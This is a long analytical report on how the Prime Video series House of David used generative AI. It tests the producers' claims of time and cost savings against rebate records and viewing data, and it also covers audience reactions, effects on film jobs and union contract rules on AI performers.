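Erwin told Runway that the Goliath scene "would have taken four or five months in a traditional process". If the team finished it in two weeks, it saved about three and a half to four and a half months and worked roughly nine to eleven times faster. Runway's figure of "5 months" saved would then be too high even by Erwin's longer estimate. The company seems to have counted the full five months without subtracting the two weeks.

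The four or five months are also an estimate of work that nobody did. Erwin has directed enough films to make a sensible guess, but he didn't say whether an effects company had quoted for the scene. He was also comparing calendar time rather than labour. Ten artists working for two weeks do twenty weeks of paid work, about as much as one artist does in four and a half months. Nobody can turn his figures into money without knowing the size of each team. The two weeks probably leave out some preparation too, since the scene grew out of test pictures Erwin had made earlier.

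Finishing one scene sooner doesn't necessarily make a show premiere earlier. The crew filmed the first season in summer 2024, according to the Hellenic Film Commission's *The biblical epic series “House of David”* (2025), and Prime Video released the Goliath scene the following March. Artists could have fitted a five-month job between the two if they had started soon after the shoot. The faster method mainly let Erwin wait longer to decide what the scene should contain.

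Chattaway quotes Erwin as saying at the NATPE conference that the team had made the whole first season "way faster". The dates partly support him, because the season premiered only about six months after the summer shoot. But artists made more than 90% of that season's effects shots by older methods, so AI can't be the main reason for the short schedule.

### What an episode cost

Thomas's figure is the most useful because it gives the cost of a finished episode. The Miami Herald's wording doesn't make clear whether he meant the two episodes he directed, the whole second season or the series, but he most likely meant the second season. Eight episodes at under $5 million each would cost less than $40 million, compared with $96 million to $120 million at the expected price. The difference is at least $56 million to $80 million, or 58 to 67 per cent.

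Even this saving is smaller than Erwin's general claim implies. An episode made for under 30 per cent of the expected cost would cost less than $3.6 million on the lower estimate and less than $4.5 million on the higher one.

Greek public records offer a partial check, because Greece refunds 40 per cent of a production's eligible spending there. The Greek media site Typologies reported one application for *House of David* with €27,750,592 of eligible spending and a rebate of €11,100,236. *The funding for Kapodistrias, Broken Vein, The Great Chimera, Rififi* (Morfidis, 2026) gave €55.4 million of eligible spending across two seasons and a rebate of about €11 million for each season.

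These sums leave out some of the production's costs, but they set a minimum for the total. Eligible spending can't exceed 80 per cent of a production's total, according to *The Economic Impact of Greece's Film and Television Production Incentive* (2025), a study by the consultancy Olsberg•SPI. A season with €27.75 million of eligible spending must therefore have cost at least €34.7 million. At $1.10 to the euro, close to the rate during filming, that is about $38 million, or $4.8 million an episode.

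Thomas's figure is only just possible. If the second season cost less than $40 million and about $30.5 million of that was eligible Greek spending, the production had less than $9.5 million for everything else, including the filming in Los Angeles. He may instead have meant the cost after the rebate, which is worth about $1.5 million an episode, so an episode could have cost up to $6.5 million before the rebate. This would still be far below $12 million, but comparing a cost after the rebate with a studio's estimate of the full cost would overstate the saving.

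The rebate also affects Erwin's comparison with larger shows. One episode of *Stranger Things* cost $30 million, according to a 2022 Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). If the first season of *House of David* cost the minimum of $38 million, it cost more than that episode before the rebate but less after it, at about $26 million. Erwin didn't name the shows he had in mind, and some may have cost more than *Stranger Things*. His remark is believable, but it is better evidence of how expensive those shows are than of how much AI saved.

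### Why AI can't explain the whole gap

The first season was already cheap, though AI contributed to only 73 of its 850 effects shots. If that season had the same $56 million to $80 million gap that Thomas's figures imply, each of the 73 shots would have had to save about $770,000 to $1.1 million for AI to account for all of it. Television effects shots more often cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The AI shots may well have been the most expensive in the season, since feathered angels in a storm are among the hardest effects to create, but they were probably not that expensive.

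The same calculation gives a less extreme result for the second season. It had 350 to 400 AI shots, so each would have had to save between $140,000 and $230,000. A wide view of two armies might conceivably save that much, but a one-second close-up of a horse would not.

Cheaper effects can also reduce a whole budget only so far. Studio executives expect efficiency gains of up to 80 to 90 per cent in visual effects and 3D assets, according to McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*. If that means the work costs a tenth as much, effects would have to make up 65 per cent of a $12 million episode's budget for those savings alone to bring it down to $5 million. To reach Cheng's "almost a fifth", they would have to make up almost 90 per cent. A drama spends too much on actors, crew, costumes and catering for effects to take up that much of its budget.

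Larger savings therefore depend on changing the shoot itself, with fewer locations, smaller sets and fewer shooting days. Cheng told Masunaga that AI productions can stay on a soundstage and use smaller crews. His estimate may suit a show planned this way from the beginning, but it doesn't describe the first two seasons of *House of David* well, because the production filmed largely on location with a big local crew. The Hellenic Film Commission says more than 600 Greek professionals worked on the first season. For the second, the production built an entire biblical village in Paiania, near Athens, according to the Greek film centre's page on the series.

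Greek spending doesn't seem to have fallen as the use of AI grew, either. Morfidis's figures suggest that the production spent about the same amount in Greece on each season, although the second had roughly five times as many AI shots and some filming moved to Los Angeles. If the figures are accurate, they would be good evidence that AI added to what was on screen without making the season cheaper. However, the total for two seasons is almost exactly double the single application that Typologies reported, so somebody may have just doubled it. Olsberg•SPI also gives a current limit of €8 million per project, which a second rebate of €11 million would exceed unless older rules or an exception applied.

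The series also had ordinary ways to save money that didn't involve software. Gunn told the Hellenic Film Commission that he and his colleagues had looked at other countries and that Greece offered "a strong economic incentive". Olsberg•SPI lists comparatively low costs among the country's strengths. The series also had a Canadian co-producer, Nomadic Pictures. Its founders see such partnerships as an opportunity while budgets tighten, according to Playback's *How Nomadic helped build Prime Video’s House of David*.

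The Greek rebate is the only large cost reduction with an exact figure, and Greek public funds pay for it. In February 2026, Morfidis listed the series among projects in final evaluation, so the producers may still have been waiting for the money. If Thomas quoted the cost after the rebate, the rebate would explain 15 to 22 per cent of the gap between his figure and the expected price.

The $12 million to $15 million figure is also uncertain. Thomas described it as what studios generally thought the show needed, by comparison with *Game of Thrones*. He didn't say anyone had drawn up a detailed budget at that price. Erwin and Gunn might have made the series for much less without AI by filming smaller battles.

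### Savings and extra scenes

Suppose a scene of falling angels would cost $1 million with traditional effects and $100,000 with AI. If the producers would otherwise have paid the $1 million, AI saves them $900,000. If they would otherwise have cut the scene, they gain a scene but the season costs $100,000 more. In both cases, a director could truthfully say that AI made the scene 90 per cent cheaper.

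Much of the AI work on *House of David* seems to belong to the second case. TheWrap reported that Erwin told Wired he didn't have the budget to create some of the second season's battles and settings physically. When he said "minuscule," he was comparing the AI shots with traditional effects, which he might not have been able to afford for those scenes either. The production could also have told the Goliath story for very little money by having Orpah narrate it over the carved reliefs that the season uses elsewhere.

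Erwin told the Miami Herald that his later miniseries about Moses, which he shot in a week, should not be compared with what it would have cost otherwise, because it "would have never been made otherwise". This is a reasonable defence of the technology, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim of "under 30 per cent of the cost", since that percentage depends on the price of an alternative he says did not exist.

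Extra scenes still have value. If 350 AI shots made the second season's war convincing, Amazon got a more impressive series for its money, which may matter more to a streaming service than spending less. One studio executive told McKinsey that when effects get cheaper, a film historically "doesn't get cheaper—it looks better", because studios put the savings into quality. Cheng has a slightly different aim. He told Masunaga that he wants to make more shows with the money Amazon already spends. If his estimate is right, the budget for one show would pay for two to five, and Amazon's total spending might not fall.

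### The same claims at Netflix

Netflix has made similar claims about *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series it released in April 2025. The makers used generative AI for a sequence of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the team had finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional tools. He also said the sequence would have been too expensive to make otherwise, according to The Decoder's *Netflix used generative AI to create a VFX scene*.

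Sarandos's figure of ten times faster is close to Erwin's estimate for the Goliath scene, which makes both a little more believable. But both men were comparing a finished sequence with a version that nobody made, and Sarandos was speaking to Netflix shareholders. He didn't give a comparable figure for cost.

Film Stories reported a budget of $15 million for *El Eternauta*, probably a fraction of what Lucasfilm spent on one episode of the *Star Wars* series *Andor*. That is $2.5 million for each of its six episodes, half of Thomas's figure for *House of David*. Yet Sarandos described only a single sequence made with AI. A series made outside Hollywood can evidently cost far less than a big American drama even when it uses very little AI, so the low cost of *House of David* is not strong evidence that AI saved money.

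A newer Netflix figure is more modest and covers more footage. In July 2026, Sarandos said that Netflix made 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for the documentary *The American Experiment* "twice as fast and at half the cost" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). The second season of *House of David* probably has a similar amount, at 20 to 30 minutes. Half the cost may be a better guide to a large batch of mixed shots than a ratio from one spectacular scene, although a documentary can tolerate pictures that would look wrong in a drama. The saving also applies only to those 17 minutes. Sarandos expected Netflix to spend the savings on more programmes, and said some productions would have had to scale back important scenes without AI.

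### What would settle the question

The most useful document would be the final cost report for each season, listing effects separately from filming and giving totals before and after the rebate. Part of this should already exist. According to Olsberg•SPI, a producer claiming the rebate must have a certified auditor check the accounts, which the Greek film centre then reviews. Those accounts would show whether the Greek side of the production cost the same in both seasons.

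The producers would need to publish the artists' hours and software fees for the AI shots, including those spent on clips they threw away. A fair comparison would also need a price for the older method. An effects company could supply one by bidding on the same storyboards, ideally without knowing what the AI version had cost. Twenty shots would be enough for a first estimate if they included some horses and hillsides as well as the angels.

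Early scripts and budgets would help show whether AI saved money or let the producers add to the series. If they had set aside money for a full battle or a storm of angels before they adopted AI, the unspent part is a saving. If the early drafts called for a few dozen soldiers and a narrator, AI made the war bigger at a small extra cost.

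## How did critics and viewers respond?

*House of David* found a large audience and got mixed reviews, but neither was a judgment of its AI shots. Most of the people who praised or criticised the series were responding to its story, and many of them had not yet seen the falling angels.

### How many people watched

In March 2025 Amazon said that the series had attracted 22 million viewers in its first 17 days, according to ComingSoon's *House of David Season 2 Renewal Confirmed, Prime Video Unveils Record Viewership*. The launch was also among the top ten American debuts for a new series. That period ended on 15 March, five days before Prime Video released the Goliath origin scene, so none of those viewers had seen the scene by then. Runway still displays the figure near the top of its page about making that scene, and says in the headline above it that the series used Runway "to Become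 Amazon's Latest Hit Series".

The series reached first place on Prime Video hours after its April finale, according to Crosswalk's *‘House of David’ Proves Power of Biblical Storytelling* (2025), and Religion Unplugged's *‘House of David’ Season 2 Delivers The Bible Epic We All Need* specifies that this was the American chart. By October the first season had reached 44 million viewers worldwide, and Erwin told Christianity Today that this was more than all the cinema tickets he had ever sold. A Movieguide headline in July 2026 put the figure at more than 40 million. ChurchLeaders' *3 Christian TV Shows Make Prime Video’s Latest Top 10 TV List* called the 44 million "views" rather than viewers and estimated that they represented 80 million people, presumably by assuming nearly two people per view.

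The ratings company Nielsen measures American viewing independently and ranks programmes by minutes watched, which a count of viewers doesn't show. *House of David* was not among its ten most-watched streaming originals in the first full week after the premiere, according to TVLine's *Gunsmoke (!) Makes Debut On Nielsen's Acquired Top 10*, or in any of the next four weeks. In the week of 10 March, the tenth-placed programme had 464 million minutes, according to TVLine's *Adolescence Makes Nielsen Top 10 Debut At No. 2*. The lowest tenth-place total in the five weeks was 344 million, in the week of 24 March, according to TVLine's *The Residence Tops Nielsen Streaming Top 10 Chart, The Pitt Rises*. An average episode of *House of David* runs 54 minutes, so Americans watched the equivalent of fewer than 6.4 million episodes that week, when seven were available.

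Three other Prime Video originals did make Nielsen's list in the week of the finale: *Reacher*, *The Bondsman* and *Bosch: Legacy*, according to What's On Disney Plus' *Mufasa*. *House of David* could still have led Prime Video's chart on the day after its finale, because Nielsen's list counts a whole week of viewing. Amazon's totals are also global, while Nielsen counts only viewing in the United States. TheWrap's *How ‘The Boys’ Final Season Ratings Stack Up* found a similar gap for the superhero series *The Boys*. Its fifth season broke the show's record on Amazon's global count, but the minutes watched in the United States fell by 19 per cent. That season reached 57 million viewers in 39 days. *House of David* was a success for a new biblical drama, but it wasn't one of the most-watched streaming series in the United States.

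The second season is harder to judge because it began on a paid channel. According to TheWrap, Wonder Project said the channel gained over half a million subscriptions in its first three weeks, while it was offering a seven-day free trial. If everyone had stayed and paid $8.99, that would have brought in about $4.5 million a month, but some probably cancelled during the trial. Others may have joined for the channel's 125 or more licensed titles. Gunn had expected a smaller audience, telling O'Hare (2025) in *‘House of David’ S2* that the 44 million people who watched the first season would not all join, "and that's OK", because they could watch later on Prime Video.

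The season entered the American top ten again when it arrived on Prime Video in March 2026. AceShowbiz's *Prime Video’s House of David Returns as Top 5 U.S. Streaming Hit* cites the tracking site FlixPatrol but is inconsistent about the ranking, with the series in the top five in its headline and sixth in its summary.

### Reviews of the drama

Few mainstream critics reviewed the series. On Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews, four of six critics liked the first season, giving it a score of 67 per cent. One more bad review would have lowered the score to 57 per cent. Viewers gave the season 89 per cent in more than 500 ratings.

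Variety's critic, Alison Herman, called the series "wooden and cheap-looking" and argued that it relied on the story's fame instead of giving viewers a reason to care. Joel Keller of Decider liked the look and the performances but found the characters no more interesting than they are in the Bible. Collider's critic was more positive, giving it seven out of ten and predicting that it could reach people outside its religious audience.

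Christian reviewers focused mainly on how the series adapted scripture. Brett McCracken of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, found it "both narratively interesting and biblically faithful". He disliked some modern-sounding speeches about self-belief and thought David's romance with Saul's daughter occasionally resembled a sentimental television film. Christianity Today's *‘House of David’ Is Faith Based—and Fantastical* (2025) praised the writers for building a mythology of giants from scattered verses and later Jewish tradition, but criticised them for sanitising David.

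Not all Christian publications liked the series. The British newspaper Evangelicals Now ran the headline "House of David? House of dullness, sadly". Signs of the Times, a Christian magazine, said the writers had invented scenes only to heighten the drama and fill time, since the Bible doesn't contain enough about Saul's rejection and David's rise for eight episodes.

The second season drew the same complaint. Christianity Today found much of the action "fairly exciting" but said it began to feel like padding, as did the many scenes of David and the princess gazing at each other. The first season covered three chapters of the Bible, and nearly all of the second covers one. This criticism bears indirectly on AI, because cheaper battles make it easier to include more of them. The reviewer wanted the plot to move faster, which better AI-generated soldiers would not have fixed.

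Keller also reviewed the second season and still thought the characters failed to connect with modern audiences. His was one of only two critics' reviews on Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 2* page, too few for the site to calculate a score. The audience score was 86 per cent, down three points, but with only a little over 50 ratings, chance alone could move it by about ten points in either direction, so the drop isn't meaningful. The season had not yet reached ordinary Prime subscribers, so the people rating it had chosen to join the paid channel and were probably already fans.

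### Reviews of the effects

Critics who commented on the look of the first season disagreed sharply. The Christian Post's *'House of David' review* called it "visually stunning" in the same week that Variety found it cheap-looking. Neither comment is specifically about the AI scene. All six reviews on Rotten Tomatoes are dated before 20 March, when the episode with that scene came out, and *Christianity Today*'s critic had watched only the first three episodes.

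Critics can receive episodes early, so the dates don't rule out that some had seen the angels. McCracken had watched all eight episodes. His long review discusses the acting, music and theology but doesn't mention the origin scene, the visual effects or AI. He may have thought the scene looked fine, or considered effects unimportant in a review for a church audience. Herman may have seen the scene too, but she called the whole season "cheap-looking", which would be odd if she meant only a few minutes of the sixth episode.

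The blogger Page, who noticed the origin scene's different style, came closer to reviewing the AI work, but did so without judging its quality.

The most relevant review of the second season is Joseph Holmes's in Religion Unplugged, because it describes the opening battle in detail. Holmes called the battle "glorious" and compared it with *The Lord of the Rings* and *Gladiator*. He especially liked the strong orange and green colouring, which reminded him of *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Heavy colouring also helps hide differences between filmed and generated shots, so he may have been praising part of what made the AI hard to see. He didn't mention AI, and the battle also includes a lot of real stunt work. His review is fair evidence that the AI shots didn't spoil the scene for an attentive viewer who already liked the series.

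An effects artist could judge the shots more exactly by checking them frame by frame for errors such as soldiers who merge or shadows that point the wrong way. The Goliath scene would be easy to check because it is continuous and its makers have discussed it publicly. The second season would be harder because its AI shots are scattered among filmed ones, and the artist could miss the most convincing of them.

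### Did popularity mean that viewers accepted AI?

Most of the 44 million people who watched House of David probably didn't know it used generative AI, so the size of the audience doesn't show that viewers approved of it. Erwin talked about AI mainly in interviews with Variety and Wired and in publicity for technology companies, which relatively few viewers of a biblical drama would have read.

The twelve audience reviews that Rotten Tomatoes displays for the two seasons fit this explanation, though they are a tiny sample. Only one mentions AI. That reviewer wanted Jewish actors and more of David's wives, joked about making "my own AI version" with a better cast, and seems not to have known that the makers had already used AI. The other reviews praise the acting, the action and the story, and one viewer was following a plan to hear the whole Bible in a year.

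The first season also had little AI for viewers to notice, probably no more than about twelve minutes. Viewers who disliked the angels could ignore them and keep watching for the duel with Goliath. Nielsen's figures provide no evidence that the AI scene attracted a new audience. In the week Prime Video released the scene, the series stayed below the 373 million minutes needed for tenth place on Nielsen's streaming chart, according to TVLine's *The Pitt Finally Cracks Nielsen Streaming Top 10 Chart*.

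Reviewers suggest more likely reasons for the show's success. McCracken compared the series with *The Chosen*, a popular drama about Jesus that had shown there was an audience for long biblical stories. Holmes had wanted Christian adventure stories since he was a boy and had rarely found any. *Christianity Today* described the series as a family-friendly alternative to *Game of Thrones*. Large battles and giants are part of that appeal, so AI may have helped to satisfy viewers even if they didn't care how the artists made those scenes.

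The second season is better evidence because its viewers could have seen the origin scene before deciding whether to return. At least some came back and paid. But they too may not have known about the AI, and those who didn't return may have stayed away because of the extra charge.

Amazon's decision to make a second season is limited evidence that viewers liked the first. TheWrap reported that Amazon had ordered only one season at first and renewed the series after it rose up the charts, but O'Hare wrote that Prime Video had agreed to two seasons from the start. The production dates favour O'Hare's account, or at least an early commitment, because the crew was already shooting the second season before the first had finished. In either case, Amazon could not have based the renewal on the public's reaction to the falling angels in the sixth episode, because ComingSoon reported the renewal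 before that episode came out.

The viewing figures support the more limited conclusion that a few hundred AI shots, mixed with real actors and locations, did not stop a willing audience from watching. This is useful to a studio deciding whether to use AI for the background of a battle, but the figures don't show how the same audience would react to a warning about AI at the start of each episode.

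### The *Fallout* recap and the anime dubs

Prime Video's customers reacted very differently to two other uses of AI in late 2025. They could tell that Amazon had used AI in both cases, and the company withdrew at least part of the material within days or weeks.

Viewers first complained about anime dubs. Amazon had added AI-generated English and Latin American Spanish voices to *Banana Fish*, *Vinland Saga* and *No Game No Life*, according to Gizmodo (2025). Viewers mocked the flat performances, but many were angrier that one of the world's richest companies had not hired voice actors. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Kadokawa and Hidive, two companies behind *No Game No Life*, said they hadn't approved an AI dub. Amazon removed the English versions but kept the Spanish ones, so it seems to have responded to the loudest complaints without abandoning AI dubbing.

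About two weeks later, fans of *Fallout*, a Prime Video series based on a video game, found mistakes in an AI-made recap of its first season. The synthetic narration dated flashbacks to the 1950s, although they take place in 2077, in a world that still has a 1950s style. The recap also misrepresented the final meeting between two main characters, Lucy and the Ghoul, as a choice for Lucy between leaving with him and dying. Amazon removed the video.

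Gérard Medioni, a Prime Video vice-president, had called Amazon's AI-powered recaps "a groundbreaking application of generative AI for streaming", according to TV Insider's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered ‘Fallout’ Recap After Angering Fanbase*. One fan pointed out that a single person who knew the season could have caught the errors by watching the recap once.

The generated battles in *House of David* can contain errors too, so errors alone don't explain the difference in response. *Fallout* fans had watched the first season and knew exactly what happened in it, whereas *House of David* viewers have no original battle to compare with the generated ones.

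The AI was also much easier to notice in the dubs. A synthetic voice replaces the voice acting throughout a dub, so listeners can't overlook it and enjoy the performance. In *House of David*, viewers still see and hear Iskander, and the artists whose work the software may have replaced never appeared on screen. Few television viewers could name the person who simulated a crowd, whereas anime fans often know voice actors by name and follow their careers.

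The dubs and the recap also added AI to programmes that people already loved, in at least one case without the rights holders' approval. Erwin, by contrast, chose to use AI in his own series, and the first season's audience had no earlier version to defend. Amazon could also withdraw the dubs and the recap easily, because deleting them leaves the programme intact. Removing 350 shots from a finished season would mean re-editing the battles. The fact that the AI shots remain in *House of David* therefore does not show that viewers approve of them.

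### What happens when viewers know

Another comparison is "1776", a series of shorts about the American Revolution that was openly made almost entirely with AI and backed by the film-maker Darren Aronofsky. Its trailer had 404 likes and 9,994 dislikes (96 per cent negative) when Dark Horizons' *Aronofsky’s AI Series “1776” Draws Backlash* reported on it. There was only about one vote for every eight views, and people who came to the trailer because they had heard about the controversy were probably more likely to vote.

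Viewers also had specific complaints. Futurism's *Independence Slop* described newly printed pamphlets that were already stained with age, teeth that were too white for the period, and a house that seemed to have modern siding. One magazine compared a Benjamin Franklin figure to Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings*. These are mostly errors in faces and close objects. *House of David* largely avoided such errors in its second season by filming its actors and using AI for their surroundings.

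Viewers have reacted similarly to AI-generated advertising. The fashion company Valentino labelled an Instagram advertisement as AI-generated, and many viewers found it cheap and unsettling, according to McGraw Hill's *AI Slop Backfires in Ads* (2026). McDonald's in the Netherlands also faced complaints about an AI-made Christmas commercial. Both companies said that people had contributed creatively, but this did little to change the public's reaction. Erwin also defends his method by pointing to the people involved, and this may not persuade viewers either. His position is stronger, though, because his viewers can see real performances on the screen.

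None of these cases shows whether people disliked the images themselves or knowing that AI was used to make them. Valentino's models turned into strange shapes, and Aronofsky's trailer had visible faults, so people might have objected without knowing how either was made. An experiment could test this by showing the same clip from David's opening battle to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one that it contained AI shots. Any lower ratings from the informed group would then be due to the disclosure. Viewers who already like the series might react less strongly than people new to it, so the experiment would need enough of both to compare them.

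Viewers' reactions may also depend on when they learn that a production used AI. Most viewers of "1776" heard that it was AI-made before or while they watched the trailer. By the time Wired published its interview with Erwin in autumn 2025, 44 million people had already watched *House of David*, so those of them who read the interview had formed an opinion of the series before learning how it used AI.

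## Does this way of working cost film workers their jobs?

Generative AI, which Erwin's team used to make its armies, almost certainly takes work from some film workers, especially extras and effects artists. Whether it also reduces total work depends on how many more productions studios make with the money they save. Hollywood employment had already fallen steeply before *House of David* appeared, so the general decline is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

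### A show that would not exist

At the NATPE conference in February 2026, Erwin blamed the lost jobs on shows becoming so expensive and slow to make that studios had stopped approving them. Chattaway reports that Erwin called AI "an antidote to job loss" and said the first season had employed 600 people.

This argument is serious because a rejected show employs nobody. If a studio approves a series only because it can use AI, the actors and camera crew gain work. The effects artists who would have built its armies by hand lose nothing, because the series would not have been made without AI. Erwin gave much the same answer when the Miami Herald asked about the extras that generated crowds had replaced on his later miniseries about Moses.

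The Moses miniseries supports the argument better than *House of David* does. Amazon ordered the first season of *House of David* before Erwin's team decided to put generated images on screen, so AI can't be the reason those 600 people had work. Erwin had the idea for the miniseries at Christmas, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI, and Amazon approved the project before the end of that month. His recent hit as a director may also have helped him get that approval.

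Comparing a show with no show at all makes sense for a single production, but a studio has a limited budget. Money that Amazon spends on Moses can't pay for another drama, which would also have employed people. And once a studio trusts the method, it can use that method on shows it would have made anyway. According to Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary promoted AI extras in October 2025 as a way to save millions of dollars. He was publicising *Marty Supreme*, in which he acted. Such savings come largely from the wages of people a production would otherwise have hired.

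### Smaller crews on more shows

Cheng wants to spread the whole budget over more shows. He told Masunaga that each crew may be smaller, but there will be more productions and they will finish sooner. He said people will move from job to job faster, "so your job totals are actually going to be bigger".

That depends on what he counts as a job. Suppose a traditional show employs 200 people for 100 days each, or 20,000 crew days.

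| Case | People per show | Days each | Shows | Jobs | Crew days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 200 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Half the crew, twice the output | 100 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Half the crew and half the time, twice the output | 100 | 50 | 2 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Half the crew and half the time, four times the output | 100 | 50 | 4 | 400 | 20,000 |

If a show needs half as many crew days, the studio has to make twice as many shows to keep employment level. If crews are half the size and finish in half the time, it has to make four times as many. The number of jobs would then double, as Cheng predicts, but the total days of work would stay the same because each job would be half as long. Crew members would also have to find a new job twice as often.

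His cost estimates don't settle whether total work will grow or shrink either. If each show costs half as much, a fixed budget pays for twice as many, but if each also needs only a quarter of the crew days, total work still falls by half. Work grows only if the cost of a show falls by a larger proportion than its crew days, for instance because the production saves mainly on travel and location fees. That is less likely if productions shift spending from wages to software and computing.

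Doubling output would also be difficult. American streaming services' output peaked at 539 series in 2022 and had fallen to 414 by 2025, according to a Los Angeles County report described in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). Doubling the 2025 number would mean 828 series, over 50% more than the 2022 peak. If only a few shows adopt the method, output would need to grow much less, but the benefit Cheng promises would also be much smaller.

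The actor and director Justine Bateman, a prominent critic of generative AI in film, sees the same shortage of work as a reason not to use it. She argues that the industry already has more workers than jobs, so it doesn't need software to do their work, and that the purpose of AI is to increase profit margins. Erwin could reply that he is trying to solve a shortage of affordable shows, not a shortage of workers. But Bateman is pointing to the weak point in both men's case, which is that a studio can keep the savings. Cheng says he intends to spend them on more programmes, but nothing obliges Amazon to do so.

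### What the employment figures show

Hall reported in November 2026 that the county's film and television industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025. That was about 53,000 jobs, or 36.3 per cent, below the 2022 peak. The peak was unusually high because the number of streaming series nationally had more than doubled since 2019, but employment in 2025 was also 21.3 per cent below its 2019 level.

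AI probably explains little of this decline. It began after 2022, but the Miami Herald described the 2025 first season of *House of David* as one of the earliest uses of generative AI in a major commercial production. The county's report attributes more than three-quarters of the fall in film production to lost market share, meaning the work went elsewhere.

A report commissioned by several Hollywood unions reached a similar conclusion about the whole country. The share of cast and crew on major studios' films who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72 to 43 per cent, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). For television, it fell from 86 to 58 per cent. *House of David* is an example, because an American company filmed it mostly in Greece and applied for a Greek rebate.

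These figures partly support Erwin. Productions move abroad largely to save money, so a cheaper way of filming in Los Angeles might bring some back. Cheng told Masunaga that AI productions could use local soundstages instead of going to London, and that Amazon had talked to "a number of bodies" about extending California's production incentives to such productions. The county's share of American wide-release films costing under $20 million also rose, from 8.3 per cent in 2019–2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2022–2025, the only budget category in which its share increased.

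The county's streaming figures are less encouraging for Cheng, because they show that more shows evidently don't guarantee more jobs. Los Angeles had 34.6 per cent of 260 American streaming series in 2019, or about 90, and 23.6 per cent of 414 in 2025, or about 98. Over the same period it lost a fifth of its jobs, though film production also halved, which accounts for some of the loss.

The 2026 figures are not much better, and they don't isolate the effect of AI either. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026) reports the American total from federal statistics, but one month's figure proves little and this one includes music. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) reports a further decline despite a larger state tax incentive. Production spending was also falling internationally. A move to LED walls would lower the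 location count even if the same people were working indoors.

Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, links AI to the loss of 200,000 American creative and media jobs since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The headline overstates the evidence, because film employment in Los Angeles peaked that year and a count starting then would show a large fall even if no studio had used AI. Better evidence would come from comparing how many days extras and effects artists work on each production, across similar shows made with and without AI.

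### Who loses work and who gains it

Even if total employment stays level, the mix of jobs changes. Two small soundstage dramas need two directors and two sets of lead actors, but they may need fewer drivers and carpenters than one drama filmed on location. A carpenter who loses work can't easily move into one of the added editing jobs.

Extras are the most directly at risk of losing work. The set for palace scenes in the Moses miniseries had room for only 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more people, according to the Miami Herald. The crew also used cardboard boxes as columns and had AI cover them with intricate carving that a set builder or sculptor might otherwise have made.

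Effects artists face a different risk. On *House of David*, they still made most of the first season's effects shots, and some of the AI shots were ones the production could never have afforded to make without AI. But the generators do the modelling and simulation work that employs many effects artists on larger productions. Rotoscoping jobs are also vulnerable. Studios had already sent much of that work to India, so American employment figures will not include many of the people who lose it.

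Location crews lose work whenever a production moves indoors. Cheng says that Los Angeles can win work back from London, but this would be a transfer of jobs as much as a gain. If *House of David* had moved indoors, hundreds of Greek workers would have lost their jobs. That hasn't happened, and the third season is filming in Greece again. Local businesses also depend on long shoots. A caterer who charges by the day, for example, earns less from a one-week shoot than from a three-month one. The number of film and television businesses in Los Angeles County, including caterers and prop houses, fell by 17.2 per cent between 2021 and 2025.

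The gains have gone to people who combine film experience with knowledge of the tools, such as the director Jeff Thomas. Erwin's new company plans to train emerging film-makers. In late June 2026, the Los Angeles Times found that almost 30 of 250 open jobs at the main studios, about 12 per cent, were related to AI (Bahamonde, 2026, *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood*). That is a large share for a new field, but very few jobs compared with the 53,000 that Los Angeles has lost.

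Erwin told the Miami Herald that "the line in the sand for me is replacing an actor," and that he wouldn't want to be in the industry if he couldn't work with actors. He kept Ben Kingsley's performance as Moses off limits to AI, although he used the technology to make Kingsley look younger. In practice, the limit protects people with speaking parts but not extras, who are also performers, since hundreds of the people in Pharaoh's palace were generated with AI.

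### What the actors' and writers' contracts require

SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, won its first detailed rules on generative AI in 2023, after a strike. The rules distinguish between copies of real people and people invented by software.

A digital replica copies a real performer's voice or likeness. Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), a producer who wants to scan an extra must normally give 48 hours' notice and get the extra's specific written consent. Time spent being scanned counts as work, and an extra who comes in only for the scan earns a day's pay. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, using the replica elsewhere in the same production also requires consent, but no further fee unless the replica plays a principal role. Using it in another production requires new consent and a negotiated payment of at least the daily minimum.

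A synthetic performer looks like a real person but does not depict any particular one. No human supplies the voice, and no actor has been hired for the role. Because there is nobody to ask for consent, the 2023 rules gave the union a right to notice and to bargain over payment "if any" when a synthetic performer takes a human role that a covered performer would have played. These rights do not cover non-human characters, which studios had long made digitally, so a wholly generated fallen angel would probably have been exempt.

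The 2026 contract, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, tightened both sets of rules. Software can now copy an extra from ordinary footage, without a scan. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the new terms make clear that such a copy is still a replica with the same protections. Producers also agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must show that value compared with a replica of a real actor, who would have rights to consent and payment.

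The union had been expected to ask for something simpler, a payment equal to an actor's wages whenever a producer used a synthetic actor. People called it the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studios refused, and the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. If they can't agree on a case, the union can go to arbitration and seek more in damages than an actor would have earned.

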